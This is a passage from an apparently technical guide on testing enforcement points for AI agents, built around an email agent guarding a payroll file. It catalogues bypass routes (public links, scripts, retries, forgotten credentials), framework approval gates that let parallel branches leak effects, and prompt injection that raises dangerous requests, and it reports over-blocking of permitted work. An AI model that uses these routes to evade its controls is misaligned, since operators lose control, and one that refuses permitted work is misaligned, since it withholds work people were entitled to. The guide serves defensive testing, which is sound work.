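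Mih uses the term "conformance vector" for a fixed input with its expected result, and distinguishes positive, negative and must-fail vectors. In the worked example, an authorisation record has the verdict "granted", and a record of the agent's action cites the authorisation record by its digest, a fingerprint of that record's contents. The verifier should accept this pair, so it is a positive vector. In the negative vector, the action record cites the digest of a different authorisation. The verifier should reach a verdict other than "accept" and give the mismatched digest as the reason.

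In the must-fail vector, the authorisation record has the verdict "approved", which is not on the verifier's list of verdicts. A person would guess that it means "granted", but the verifier must refuse, which in Mih's terms means reporting the defect and giving no verdict. A test that checked only that the result was not "accept" would pass a verifier that returned "conditional". Mih points out that a suite of such tests would pass a verifier that never refuses anything.

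A negative test for the email agent should likewise require that no message arrives and that the enforcement point reports the expected reason. A test that accepts any response other than "sent" could pass even if the mail tool returned "queued" and delivered the payroll file ten minutes later, or dropped the attachment and pasted its contents into the message. The reason also distinguishes a denial, where the control read the grants and found none that fits, from a refusal to decide, where it could not read them. Both stop the email, but operators have to repair something only after a refusal to decide.

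### Testing the tests

A test can pass without checking anything. Mutation probes detect this by making a change that should reverse the test's result. Mih requires a probe for every category of must-fail case and does not count a category as tested without one.

Testers can use two kinds of probe. The first repairs the input to check the cause of a refusal. In case 6, the tester changes the grant's status from "approved" to "active", and the email should now arrive. If it doesn't, something else caused the original refusal, such as a broken mail connection. The second damages the control to check whether the suite detects faults. The tester removes a condition from a copy of the enforcement point and reruns the suite, which should now fail. Mih's general rule describes the second kind of probe, but the worked example uses the first.

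Damaging the email agent's enforcement point gives these results:

| Change to the enforcement point | Case that now fails |
|---|---|
| Ignore the file named in the grant | 3 |
| Accept a grant at the exact moment it ends | 4 |
| Allow emails when the database is offline | 5 |
| Treat an unknown status as active | 6 |
| Ignore the recipient named in the grant | None |

The six cases would not detect an enforcement point that lets an approved file go to anyone. In case 2, the control refuses because no grant names the payroll file, so the case doesn't test whether the control checks the recipient. The suite needs a seventh case, in which the agent tries to send the budget file to a stranger while a grant to send it to the auditor is active.

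A mutation can go undetected even when no test case is missing. If the mail server repeats the recipient check, removing the first check changes nothing the test can observe. The tester then has to test each layer separately or accept that the suite covers only the two together.

Mih adds two practices for handling policy changes. Each test vector records the versions of the rules that produced its expected result, so the tester knows which results to derive again. Language models may propose test cases, but the expected results must come from the fixed rules. This works only for terms that people have already defined.

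Two independent implementations should also agree on every test vector, and someone should trace any disagreement to a stated rule. Mih reports a run in which two implementations agreed on only a minority of the shared vectors, partly because of a precondition that neither side had written down.

### When one case per class is enough

Repeating a test case adds almost nothing if the enforcement point is deterministic, so the tester can group requests that the program treats alike and try one from each group. Auditors apply this reasoning to automated controls and call it a "test of one", because a program that compared one invoice with its purchase order will compare the next in the same way, while a clerk who checked one correctly may overlook the next.

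The reasoning fails if the classes are wrong. "Outside addresses" looked like a single class until the solver found stranger@notcompany.example. Testers therefore need to read the policy, and preferably the code, before deciding that one case represents its class.

The result also holds only while the control stays the same. *AS 2201*, the internal-control audit standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if two conditions are met. The auditor must verify that the control has not changed, and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective and still be tested. The standard warns that an automated control may depend on tables and parameters, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. It also advises repeating the baseline test after a time,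 and gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts that stops working when negative ones appear.

For the email agent, the parameters include the policy file, the list of internal domains and the format of tool calls. An annual audit needs rules about when to repeat a test because testing takes staff time. A suite that runs in minutes can run after every change. It can also run on a schedule, in case a vendor changes something without notice.

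This approach does not work for decisions that involve a language model. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a US body whose internal-control framework many companies use, describes generative AI as probabilistic and advises treating its outputs as claims that need validation. It contrasts generative AI with the rule-based software robots that COSO's earlier guidance covered. Suppose the company adds a model that reads outgoing emails and blocks those that appear to contain salary data. One correct block doesn't show that the model will block the same email again, or a paraphrase of it. The tester has to run many emails through the model, several times each, and report how often its decisions are correct.

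Where a system has both a model and a deterministic enforcement point, the tester should send tool calls directly to the enforcement point as well as testing the whole agent. In a whole-agent test, the model may decline a request before the enforcement point receives it. At the most permissive level of Uchibeke's contest, 202 of 788 attempts never reached the policy engine because the model did not request a transfer, so those attempts tested only the model.

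### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a control with a model in the loop passes *n* negative tests without a failure. Let *p* be the probability that it lets a forbidden request through. If the tests are independent and resemble the requests that the control will meet in use, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* for which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

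(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 passes it gives a bound of 3 per cent, and the exact equation gives 2.95 per cent.

Suppose the email agent proposes 50,000 external emails a year, of which 2,000 should not go out. A failure rate of 2.95 per cent, which the 100 clean tests cannot rule out, would let through about 59 of those 2,000. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the tester would need about 6,000 clean tests, three times the yearly number of forbidden requests. The calculation uses 2,000 rather than 50,000 because *p* is the failure rate on forbidden requests only.

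The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Running 20 phrasings five times each gives fewer than 100 independent samples of what users write, because the five runs of one phrasing are likely to succeed or fail together.

The bound does not apply to an attacker's requests, because it concerns an average over randomly drawn requests and an attacker looks for the request on which the control is weakest. If a filter fails on only one phrasing in a million, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time.

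Attackers can also retry, and could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. If the control's true failure rate were 2.95 per cent, the chance that 100 independent attempts would all fail would be 5 per cent, so the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A clean run of 100 tests does not rule out a failure rate that high.

### Rules about sequences

The email rule covers only attachments, so the agent could read the payroll file, summarise it and send the summary in the body of an email. Each step is permitted and would pass a test that checks calls one at a time. To prevent the leak, the company needs a rule about the sequence of calls. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file may not email anyone outside the company during the same task without a grant.

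Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. A policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path of steps it has taken so far, *s* is the step it proposes and Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it gives the same answer whatever came before. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but the formula shows what a test case has to specify. A case for a sequence rule needs a history, and sometimes the histories of other agents, as well as a final call.

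The most informative cases keep the final call fixed and vary the history:

- The agent reads the canteen menu, then emails a supplier. The email should arrive.
- The agent reads the payroll file, then sends the same email. The control should refuse it.
- The agent sends the email, then reads the payroll file. The email should arrive.

If the first two cases have the same outcome, the control does not use the history. The third case tests whether the control takes the order into account.

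One of the paper's example policies blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if no human approval appears earlier in the path. As worded, an approval for a different action would satisfy it. An employee could approve sending the budget file to the auditor, and the agent could then send the payroll file to a stranger. A test that includes an approval for the wrong action would expose this flaw, which a test with no approval would miss.

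Policies can also jointly block an action that none of them would block alone. Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' separate results (π) into a single score, *v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π), which is the probability of at least one violation if the policies are independent. Three policies that each return 0.2 give 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, so an organisation that blocks actions scoring above 0.4 would refuse this one. Testing each policy separately would not reveal that this work is being blocked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, and comparing the results with real execution traces.

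Limits on totals are another kind of sequence rule. Uchibeke acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call separately, so several small transfers can together exceed a limit that none exceeds alone. The sample passport allows up to 5,000 per transaction and 25,000 a day. Five payments of 4,900 fit within the daily cap, so a test should submit a sixth and check that it is refused. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

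Nobody can test every sequence of calls, since even three tools allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of ten calls. But the payroll rule sorts these sequences into a few states, according to whether the agent has read a confidential file and whether a matching grant is active, so a short suite can cover every change from one state to another. Some longer runs are still necessary because the control may fail to track the state. For example, the agent might read the payroll file hundreds of steps before sending the email, or a sub-agent might read it and pass on a summary. Kaptein and colleagues consider it an open question what a sub-agent's history should add to the main agent's. Parallel calls can also run before the shared state is updated, so adversarial tests of timing are needed.

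### Microsoft's comparison of three controls

Microsoft (2026) released two open-source tools in June that are relevant to both rates and sequences. ASSERT generates test cases from a written requirement, runs them on an agent and has a language model judge the recorded runs. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Control Specification* describes the other tool, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which covers policy enforcement while an agent runs and comes with a reference implementation.

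Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, published in August, applied both tools to a demonstration agent for bank support. The agent had to verify authorisation before it read or changed the data of any customer in a sensitive risk tier. The bank's deposit accounts already had a deterministic, tested control on the server, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called it. Every test of the control could therefore pass while the agent disclosed a loan record. A test suite can find this failure of non-bypassability only by submitting the same forbidden request through every service. The email agent's test cases should likewise run through every tool that can send a file.

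Microsoft compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts: the original, one with a stronger warning in its prompt, and one with an ACS rule written in Rego, a policy language. In a second test, with 120 new cases, the agent had to resist people who used pressure or claimed unverified authority. No data field separates such requests from legitimate ones, so the ACS control in this test was a model that classified each request.

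| Test | Version | Forbidden behaviour | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation, 72 prompts | Original | 8% | 0% |
| | Stronger prompt | 6% | 0% |
| | ACS rule | 0% | 0% |
| Unverified authority, 120 cases | Original | Not stated | 27% |
| | Stronger prompt | 0% | 47% |
| | ACS classifier | 0% | 27% |

Over-blocking here means failing to do what the policy permits, such as refusing a properly authorised request. The second test shows why a suite needs positive cases. The stronger prompt and the classifier look equally good when judged only on forbidden behaviour, but the prompt made the agent fail on nearly half of the legitimate work.

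Microsoft also ran 72 multi-turn scenarios to add pressure and test the order of tool calls. It kept these separate from the 72 prompts but does not report separate violation rates for them, so the published figures do not show how much harder the longer conversations were for each version.

The differences in the first test are small. If all 72 prompts count towards the rates, 8 per cent is about six prompts and 6 per cent is about four. The classifier's zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if all 120 cases had been forbidden requests, the upper bound would be about 2.5 per cent, and it is higher because some were legitimate. For the Rego rule, the better evidence is the rule itself, which anyone can read. The published excerpt treats a record without a risk tier as "standard", so a new service that omitted the field would escape the check. A test that omits the field would reveal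 this. The excerpt also runs after the tool call, so it can keep a record from the model but cannot stop a payment.

Microsoft tested its own tools on its own demonstration agent, with cases that one of those tools generated. It presents the results as an illustration of the workflow, not as a benchmark. The model judge adds further uncertainty. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports that model judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent between humans, so a gap of two percentage points between two versions could come from the judge. A program can check the order of actions, such as whether verification came before the read, from the recorded tool calls without a judge. Microsoft warns that vague specifications produce vague scenarios, and that a result from ASSERT is not a certificate of compliance.

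### Tests written by the builder

Developers increasingly have a coding agent write both an enforcement point and its tests. If the agent misunderstands the rule, the code and the tests can contain the same mistake, so the tests pass anyway. The agent may also understand the rule but leave parts of it untested, so a later change can break those parts unnoticed.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured how much an independent tester adds. They used three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, each with ten written requirements. Five times per service, a coding agent wrote the program and its own tests. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation or tests, then wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the program. Sion and April ran both sets of tests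 against 46 deliberately faulty versions of the services.

The builder's tests detected 85.1 per cent of the faults on average, and the independent tests detected 95.4 per cent. The independent tests detected 11 faults more often, the builder's tests detected one more often, and 34 showed no difference. The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the weakness was in the coverage of its tests. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request, and this key must belong to the user. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it. Two faults tied such an identifier to a login session instead. The builder's tests missed them in all ten chances to detect them, while the independent tests caught them six times.

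The advantage did not appear on the loans service, where both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. An independent tester from another provider also detected 85.1 per cent, no better than the builder. This comparison used only one pair of models, so the result could reflect the second model's ability. The study suggests that a fresh reading of the specification matters more than a different supplier. Independent testers who started from the specification also raised questions about unclear requirements, which an organisation would want answered before deciding what the control should refuse.

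Sion and April propose treating the builder's tests for an authorisation control as a development aid, not as evidence for release. They would require the independent tests to detect every mutation of an access check, whereas examples may be enough for a tool that formats text. The builder should receive the inputs that caused failures but not the tests, so it cannot write code just to pass them.

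Independent tests can be wrong. When Sion and April used them as a release gate, they blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of the blocks came from a defect in the software that ran the tests, which called every test without arguments. Tests that needed arguments therefore failed on every program, including the reference version. With those tests run properly, the gate still blocked correct programs in 8 runs. After Sion and April removed every test that failed on the reference version, it blocked correct programs in 2 runs, both over passwords with unusual characters, which the specification did not mention.

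Only 0.7 per cent of these independent tests had a wrong oracle, but small error rates add up when a gate requires every test to pass. If each of 100 tests independently had a 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs would fail at least one. A team that is wrongly blocked every week will be tempted to override the gate even when it is right. Running every new test on a version known to be correct catches many of these errors early. A test that cannot run should count as undecidable, because it provides no evidence about the control.

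## Adversarial tests and the search for paths around a control

Non-bypassability is the hardest of the seven properties to test. A test suite sends its requests to the enforcement point, but a bypass is a path that avoids it. The suite can therefore pass even though an agent can send a payroll file out of the company by another route. The bypass won't appear in the enforcement point's log either, because the log records only the requests that arrive there.

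*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for checking grants before high-risk actions, specifies that the enforcement point acts only on a valid grant. It does not claim global non-bypassability, meaning that every path to the action's effect requires such a grant, which depends on the system around the enforcement point.

To gather evidence about that system, a verifier can list every route to the effect and show, by configuration or construction, that each one is either closed or passes through the enforcement point. The verifier can then search for exceptions.

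### Listing every route to an effect

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give an exact condition for the absence of bypasses. The system is closed for an action *a* if

for every available path π: π ~ *a* ⇒ Governed(π, *a*) ∨ Denied(π),

where π ~ *a* means that path π can produce an effect equivalent to *a*. Every such path must either go through the authorisation procedure for *a* or be blocked.

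Under this condition, paths are equivalent if they have the same effect, even if they use different tools. For the email agent, the effect is that a company file reaches an outsider. A public link to the file, a calendar invitation with the file attached and a script that uploads it are all equivalent paths, although none uses the mail tool.

Testers can start with the accounts and tools that configuration inspection shows the agent can reach. *ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on faster authorisation checks, lists other routes the control must cover: retries, alternative credentials, direct calls to a service's software library, shell commands and background workers. Retries are easy to overlook. For example, the enforcement point may check an email once, after which a background worker keeps resending it without another check. *From Intent to Execution Grant* adds administrative interfaces and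 components that do not enforce the grant.

Son (2026) built Anima OS, an experimental operating system whose kernel, its most privileged part, checks agents' tool calls. The first version of the paper, *Governed MCP*, claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed this check. Son later rebuilt the program that enumerates the paths, found 59, and withdrew the claim. Of the 59, 43 pass the check and ten don't need it, because they only read metadata or reach no protected resource. The remaining six reach resources without any check, and they include functions that fetch data and send messages.

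The share of mediated paths, 43 of 59, is a poor measure of the risk, because a single unchecked function for sending messages may be enough to leak a file. The list is also limited to synchronous calls, and Son names conditions it does not test, such as the correctness of the compiler that keeps agents inside their sandbox.

### Closing the routes

Since any list may be incomplete, the best evidence also covers routes that nobody listed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation gateway on a separate machine from the agent, has three measures against bypasses:

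- A program scans the configuration files of common agent runtimes and reports a failure if built-in shell, file or web tools overlap with the gateway.
- The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host's files.
- Only the gateway holds credentials. The agent refers to them by placeholder names, and the gateway fills in the real ones after it has authorised a call.

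The scan finds only the overlaps its author anticipated, while the network restriction also stops a tool that nobody knew about. *aiAuthZ* ranks the credential measure as the strongest, but that measure alone wouldn't stop an upload to a public website that requires no login.

The receiving side can enforce the same limit. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for a proxy between agents and their tools, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which they identify cryptographically, so an agent that knows a server's address still can't connect to it directly. A verifier can confirm this in each server's settings, but the guarantee doesn't cover an old server that someone forgot to reconfigure.

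A tool that has been removed from the agent's menu but can still be called needs a check when it runs, as *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out. The paper limits its evidence to complete requests and responses on the web connections that its software supports. A claim that a control cannot be bypassed should come with a similar statement of scope, so that readers know which routes it leaves out.

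For the email agent, the work so far might produce this table:

| Route for a file | What should close or check it | How to look for an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mail tool | Only the enforcement point has credentials for the mail server | Try to log in to the mail server with the agent's account |
| Public link | The folder reader's account has no right to create links | Try to create a link with that account |
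| Script | Network rules allow connections only to the enforcement point | Try to reach an outside test server from the agent's process |
| Retry | The background worker submits every attempt for a new decision | Stop the enforcement point while an email is in the queue |
| Forgotten credential | The mail server accepts only the enforcement point's identity | Put a valid test credential in the agent's folder and try to use it |

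### Testing with the gate switched off

Many organisations first run a new control in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have decided but lets every action through. *ZeroGate* notes that this can reveal missing connections and operational problems but can't show that the control actually blocks actions. It recommends that operators test the whole deployment when they switch to enforcement, by calling the destination directly with the agent's real credentials, stopping the gate, and checking that no other worker can still perform the protected operation.

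Switching off the gate is a particularly useful test because the result is easy to judge. With the email agent's gate off, no file should leave by any route, with or without a grant. If a file arrives at the tester's outside server, a bypass exists, even if the tester can't yet explain it. The tester should first confirm that an approved file arrives when the gate is on.

The tests should also run on the same arrangement of machines as production. *ZeroGate* warns that copying the gate's database cannot enforce single-use permissions or total quotas across all copies. If two copies each accept the same single-use permission to send a file, the agent can send it twice, and a test on one machine would not reveal this.

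### Pauses that leave part of the agent running

An agent's action can also take effect despite a control inside the agent framework, even without a spare credential or an attacker. Frameworks offer approval gates, cancellation and timeouts, and an operator may reasonably expect each to stop the agent. By July 2026, the developer of SoundGate, an enforcement point that runs outside the framework, had tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none fully met this expectation.

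The expectation has four clauses:

- An effect that needs approval waits until a person has decided.
- A rejected effect never happens.
- An effect that has already happened does not happen again when the agent resumes.
- After a cancellation or timeout, the run causes no further effects.

The test programs, or probes, contained no language model. Each ran a fixed plan and checked the result against a fixed criterion, such as whether the effect occurred before the person's decision. Any violation therefore came from the framework, not from a model's choice. Every verdict was the same in at least three separate environments.

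| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes for tools on worker threads, no for asynchronous tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes for tools on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes for tools on worker threads, no for asynchronous tools | Yes |
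| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes for tools on worker threads, no for asynchronous tools | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate before execution | Not tested | Yes | The effect lands before the framework reports the timeout |

The timeout results for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework are weaker than the rest. The tested versions had no built-in time limit for a run, so the probe used a deadline in the surrounding program. The OpenAI framework avoids one unsafe case by not allowing its own timeout to be attached to a synchronous tool.

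A sibling leak is a violation that occurs during an approval pause in a workflow with parallel branches. For example, one branch asks a manager to approve the release of the budget file, and another emails the file to the auditor before the manager responds.

1. The framework starts both branches in the same step.
2. The approval branch reaches its gate, and the framework suspends that branch only.
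3. The other branch continues and sends the email.
4. The step ends, and the manager's approval request appears.
5. The manager rejects the request, but the auditor already has the file.

A faster response from the manager would make no difference, because the email goes out before the request appears. The second clause fails along with the first, since a rejection can't stop an email that has already gone out.

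SoundGate's developer generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph to find out exactly when the leak occurs. Each workflow had three to eight nodes, one approval gate and one to three effects.

| Position of the effect | Executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

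The outcome depended entirely on the effect's position. These figures contradict the claim that nothing happens while LangGraph waits for approval, but support the narrower claim that an effect behind the gate waits. Framework maintainers could fairly reply that a gate on one branch was never meant to hold another, but an operator who writes "require approval before sending" is unlikely to know how the framework schedules branches. A verifier should therefore check where each approval gate is relative to the effect it is supposed to control.

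The other violations have different causes. In both versions of LangGraph, a node that pauses for approval restarts from the beginning when the run resumes. If it sent an email before asking for approval, it sends the email again. Frameworks that store the results of completed work avoid this. After a cancellation, a tool on a worker thread may keep running because the framework cannot interrupt it, so its effect can occur after the caller receives confirmation that the run has stopped. Timeouts fail in the same way when the caller stops waiting at the deadline but the tool keeps running.

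Replacing the framework with a more robust engine solves only part of the problem. Temporal, a workflow engine that keeps a durable record of completed steps, did not repeat effects in the same set of probes. However, it still let a parallel effect run during an approval pause, and some tools finished their work after a cancellation or timeout. Operators may assume otherwise, but this behaviour is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and does not imply that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

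### How often models trigger the leak

A sibling leak requires the model to request a consequential action together with another call. SoundGate's developer measured this in 300 runs per live model, using three tasks chosen because they tend to produce such requests.

| Model | Leaks without SoundGate | Leaks with SoundGate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 0 |
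| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| Total, of 1,200 runs | 215 | 0 |

Whenever a model made the combined request, the effect leaked. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the workflow put the approval on one branch and the effect on the other. The informative figure is how often models make the request, which ranged from 0 to 44 per cent across the four models. All four are now old, so the rates for current models may differ.

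An earlier measurement on ten tasks shows that a test can produce a misleading zero. Three models hardly ever combined calls when the developer reached them through a shared routing service. As a control, the developer removed the consequential tool, leaving two harmless ones that a model had no reason to call separately. GPT-4o still combined them in 12 of 15 trials, but the three models did so in none of 90, so their zeros were not evidence of caution. Through a different provider, Llama 3.3 combined a consequential call with a harmless one in 64 of 769 usable runs.

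On more natural work, the leak was mostly latent. GPT-4o and a Claude model worked through customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that SoundGate's developer did not write. They usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches with a consequential call also contained a harmless read, but nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more changes. None of Claude's did. Such batches are possible because 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

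A search of public bug reports had similar results. It found 13 reports from other users about stop controls that failed, including five about missing barriers between parallel approvals. None described an effect that occurred while someone was deciding. Users may not notice such effects, but these reports are not evidence that they are common.

Hostile input can change a model's usual behaviour, so that behaviour is not a control, and a low rate of dangerous requests in ordinary use is a poor estimate of the rate under attack. When the developer placed hostile instructions in material that four models had to process, the models made the dangerous combined request in 121 of 400 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 95 of these and Gemini for none. The action took effect during the pause in all 121 cases without SoundGate and in none with it.

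### A gate outside the framework

SoundGate places the decision where the effect begins. A small wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, submits the proposed effect to a separate process and performs it only if the answer is "release". SoundGate identifies an effect by its run and by a key that must stay the same when the agent repeats the request. It then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
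2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still run its branches in the wrong order, but if a branch runs too early, SoundGate now holds its request. In the tests, SoundGate blocked every violation that the probes had found on the six frameworks. It also released all 20 legitimate changes in a trial on τ-bench, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The trial was small, but it at least shows that the gate does not work by refusing everything.

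SoundGate's rule against duplicates depends on the key. If a framework assigns a new identifier each time it repeats a call, SoundGate will treat the repeated call as new and release the effect again. A tester should therefore force a resume and compare the keys from before and after it.

Its developer proved some claims about a mathematical model of the gate and only tested others on the running code:

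| Object | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one operation at a time | Proof | The four clauses hold |
| Model, concurrent operations on four runs and three keys | Search of every reachable state | No violation in 74,805,201 states |
| Model, any number of runs and keys | Proof | The clauses hold |
| Code compared with the model | Random sequences | No difference in 12 million operations |
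| Code compared with the model, two runs and two keys | Every operation from every reachable state | No difference in 14,580 transitions |
| Code with two competing threads | Every possible order of their steps | No violation in three test programs |
| Server | 180,000 malformed inputs | No input released an effect |

The proofs cover the whole model, but the evidence that the code matches the model comes from tests, which are unusually thorough. To check the tests, the developer introduced five faults into the code. Comparing every transition caught four. The fifth mattered only when a decision and a cancellation arrived at the same moment, and the test with competing threads caught it.

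These results cover only effects that reach the gate. The overall claim is that the four clauses hold if every effect waits for a release. A single tool without the wrapper makes that condition false, and nothing in the table would show it.

Developers can satisfy the condition by convention, wrapping every tool and scanning the code for any they missed. A forgotten tool fails open, because its effect goes out without a check. The operating system can provide a stronger guarantee by refusing every network connection from the tool's process except those to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails closed with a visible error. SoundGate's developer tested this confinement with five frameworks, and the operating system refused the unwrapped connection each time. Network rules do not cover shared files or communication between programs on the same machine. In a separate test, an unwrapped tool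 escaped through all three such channels, but further restrictions blocked every one.

Confinement also prevents the tool from contacting the mail server, so the company needs a trusted component outside the confinement to send released emails. The verifier has to examine that component too.

### A proof that assumes a single channel

Some papers present as a theorem the claim that a control cannot be bypassed. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance layer between an AI agent and a robot. An admission check decides whether the agent may use a capability at all, and a policy check decides whether a particular use is acceptable. The paper's first proposition is that no request reaches the robot without passing both checks.

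The proof supposes that a request reached the robot without passing both checks, and derives a contradiction. The architecture has only one channel to the robot, which runs through both checks, and a refusal at either one stops the request. Any request that reached the robot must therefore have passed both.

The proof shows that the two checks, placed one after the other on a single channel, stop anything that either of them refuses. The logic is valid, but it rests on the assumption that the robot has only one channel. On a real robot, a maintenance port or a second program with access to the motors would make that assumption false.

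Qin and colleagues offer an audit of 240,000 decision logs as empirical confirmation. Under their framework, no logged request reached the robot without passing both checks. But the logs come from the governance layer, so a command that bypassed the layer might not appear in them. The logs also all come from a simulation, and they cover five other methods as well as the framework.

To support the premise, a verifier would need evidence from the robot's side of the boundary:

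- an inventory of every interface through which the robot accepts commands
- settings that make each of these interfaces reject any sender except the governance layer
- a record kept by the robot of all commands received, matched against the layer's decisions
- attempts to command the robot directly from the agent's machine, with the governance layer running and with it stopped.

Uchibeke states the equivalent premise openly, as trust in the platform.

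A control that checks every action can still make wrong decisions. In 1,000 trials, 17 of the 507 unauthorised actions passed both checks that Qin and colleagues describe. Son's full set of checks, which includes a language model, let through 7 of 37 dangerous requests in a benchmark. Fixing these errors requires better rules or a better classifier, rather than the change to the architecture that a bypass would require.

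### What adversarial testing adds

In an adversarial test, people or programs look for any way to reach a forbidden outcome. For the email agent, the outcome could be that a marked test file arrives at an outside server without a grant that names it. This definition doesn't specify a method, so it also covers routes missing from the verifier's list. The tester should use a copy of the system with invented data, because a successful attack has a real effect.

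What testers can find depends on what they know and are allowed to access. In the banking contest that Uchibeke reports, participants triggered 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions, but they could not read the policy. To test for bypasses, the company should give testers the architecture diagram, the policy and every credential the agent holds, since an attacker who controls the agent would have those credentials too.

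After confirming a breach, the tester should reduce it to the shortest sequence of steps that still produces it, find out which assumption failed, and add the sequence to the automated test suite. Fixing the cause matters more than blocking the particular attack. If the file left through a public link, for example, blocking that link does not stop the folder reader's account from creating another.

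A search that finds no breach is harder to interpret, because the zero-failure bound does not apply to attacks. A thousand attempts to persuade the model may all test the same route and miss another, such as a request from a background worker. The report should therefore state which routes the searchers tried, what access they had, how long they spent and which version they attacked. Readers can then assess a claim such as "No bypass found in 40 hours on these six routes". Such a result is some evidence that the control can't be bypassed, but it doesn't prove it.

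### Does formal verification make adversarial tests unnecessary?

An organisation that has proved the logic inside its gate correct can largely skip adversarial tests of that logic, because the proof already covers every case that a test could try. Once SoundGate's developer had proved that the model never releases a rejected effect, testing thousands more sequences of rejections on the model would have added nothing.

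The objection fails for behaviour that the model does not cover. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which seeks formal guarantees that hold for every possible agent, gives the example of an agent that might delete or send messages in a mailbox while a tool is still reading it. The tool's effects then depend on what the agent does at the same time. A proof could model one particular agent, but it would not apply to others, or it could try to cover every change that any agent might make. The paper instead takes the classical approach of restricting the agent's access so that it can act only through the tools. This isolation provides complete mediation, and the proof about a tool assumes that none of the agent's processes runs alongside it.

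Isolation depends on the machines, accounts and network rules. Part of it may also be provable, but that proof would assume that the operating system and hardware behave as described. A verifier eventually has to check these assumptions against the real system, and one direct way is to try to violate them. In the mailbox example, a tester would start a tool that reads the mailbox, then try to use one of the agent's own processes to change a message.

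SoundGate's history also shows that the methods find different faults. Random testing found that the gate could release the same effect twice if the agent resubmitted a held request as one that needed no approval. Model checking later found that a late rejection could leave an effect recorded as both released and rejected. The developer fixed both faults and added tests for them.

A proof about the gate's logic stays valid until someone changes that logic, but evidence about routes around the gate can become outdated much sooner, whenever an administrator adds a tool, a credential or a network rule. An organisation with such a proof can therefore spend less effort on attacking the gate's decisions. After each such addition, however, it should repeat the direct connection attempts and the test with the gate switched off.

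## Testing revocation

Even if every effect passes through the enforcement point, some may depend on permissions that have ended. When an employee withdraws a permission, work that the agent started earlier may be waiting in a queue or running on another company's server. Under the email rule, once a permission is withdrawn, no attachment that depends on it may reach an outside mail server.

A revocation test doesn't require everything to stop. An email that the auditor's server accepted a second before the revocation stays sent, and a colleague's email under a separate grant should still go out. The test also doesn't cover cases where the file behind a grant changed but nobody withdrew the grant, or the legal question of whether outsiders may still rely on the agent's former authority.

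*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" for anything that can keep a permission in use after the original process has ended. Delegated credentials, scheduled jobs, queued messages and reservations with outside providers are all carriers. A revocation test has to check what happens to each of them.

### Four observations that do not show revocation

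Operators often treat one of the following observations as proof that an agent has stopped.

| Observation | What it establishes | What can still cause an effect |
|---|---|---|
| The task service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Delegated tasks, prepared operations and messages already handed over |
| The agent's process exits | One process has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and credentials held elsewhere |
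| The authorisation server revokes the token | The server no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, remembered decisions and work that a service accepted earlier |
| The local queue is empty | No message is waiting in that queue | Messages in transit or in another queue |

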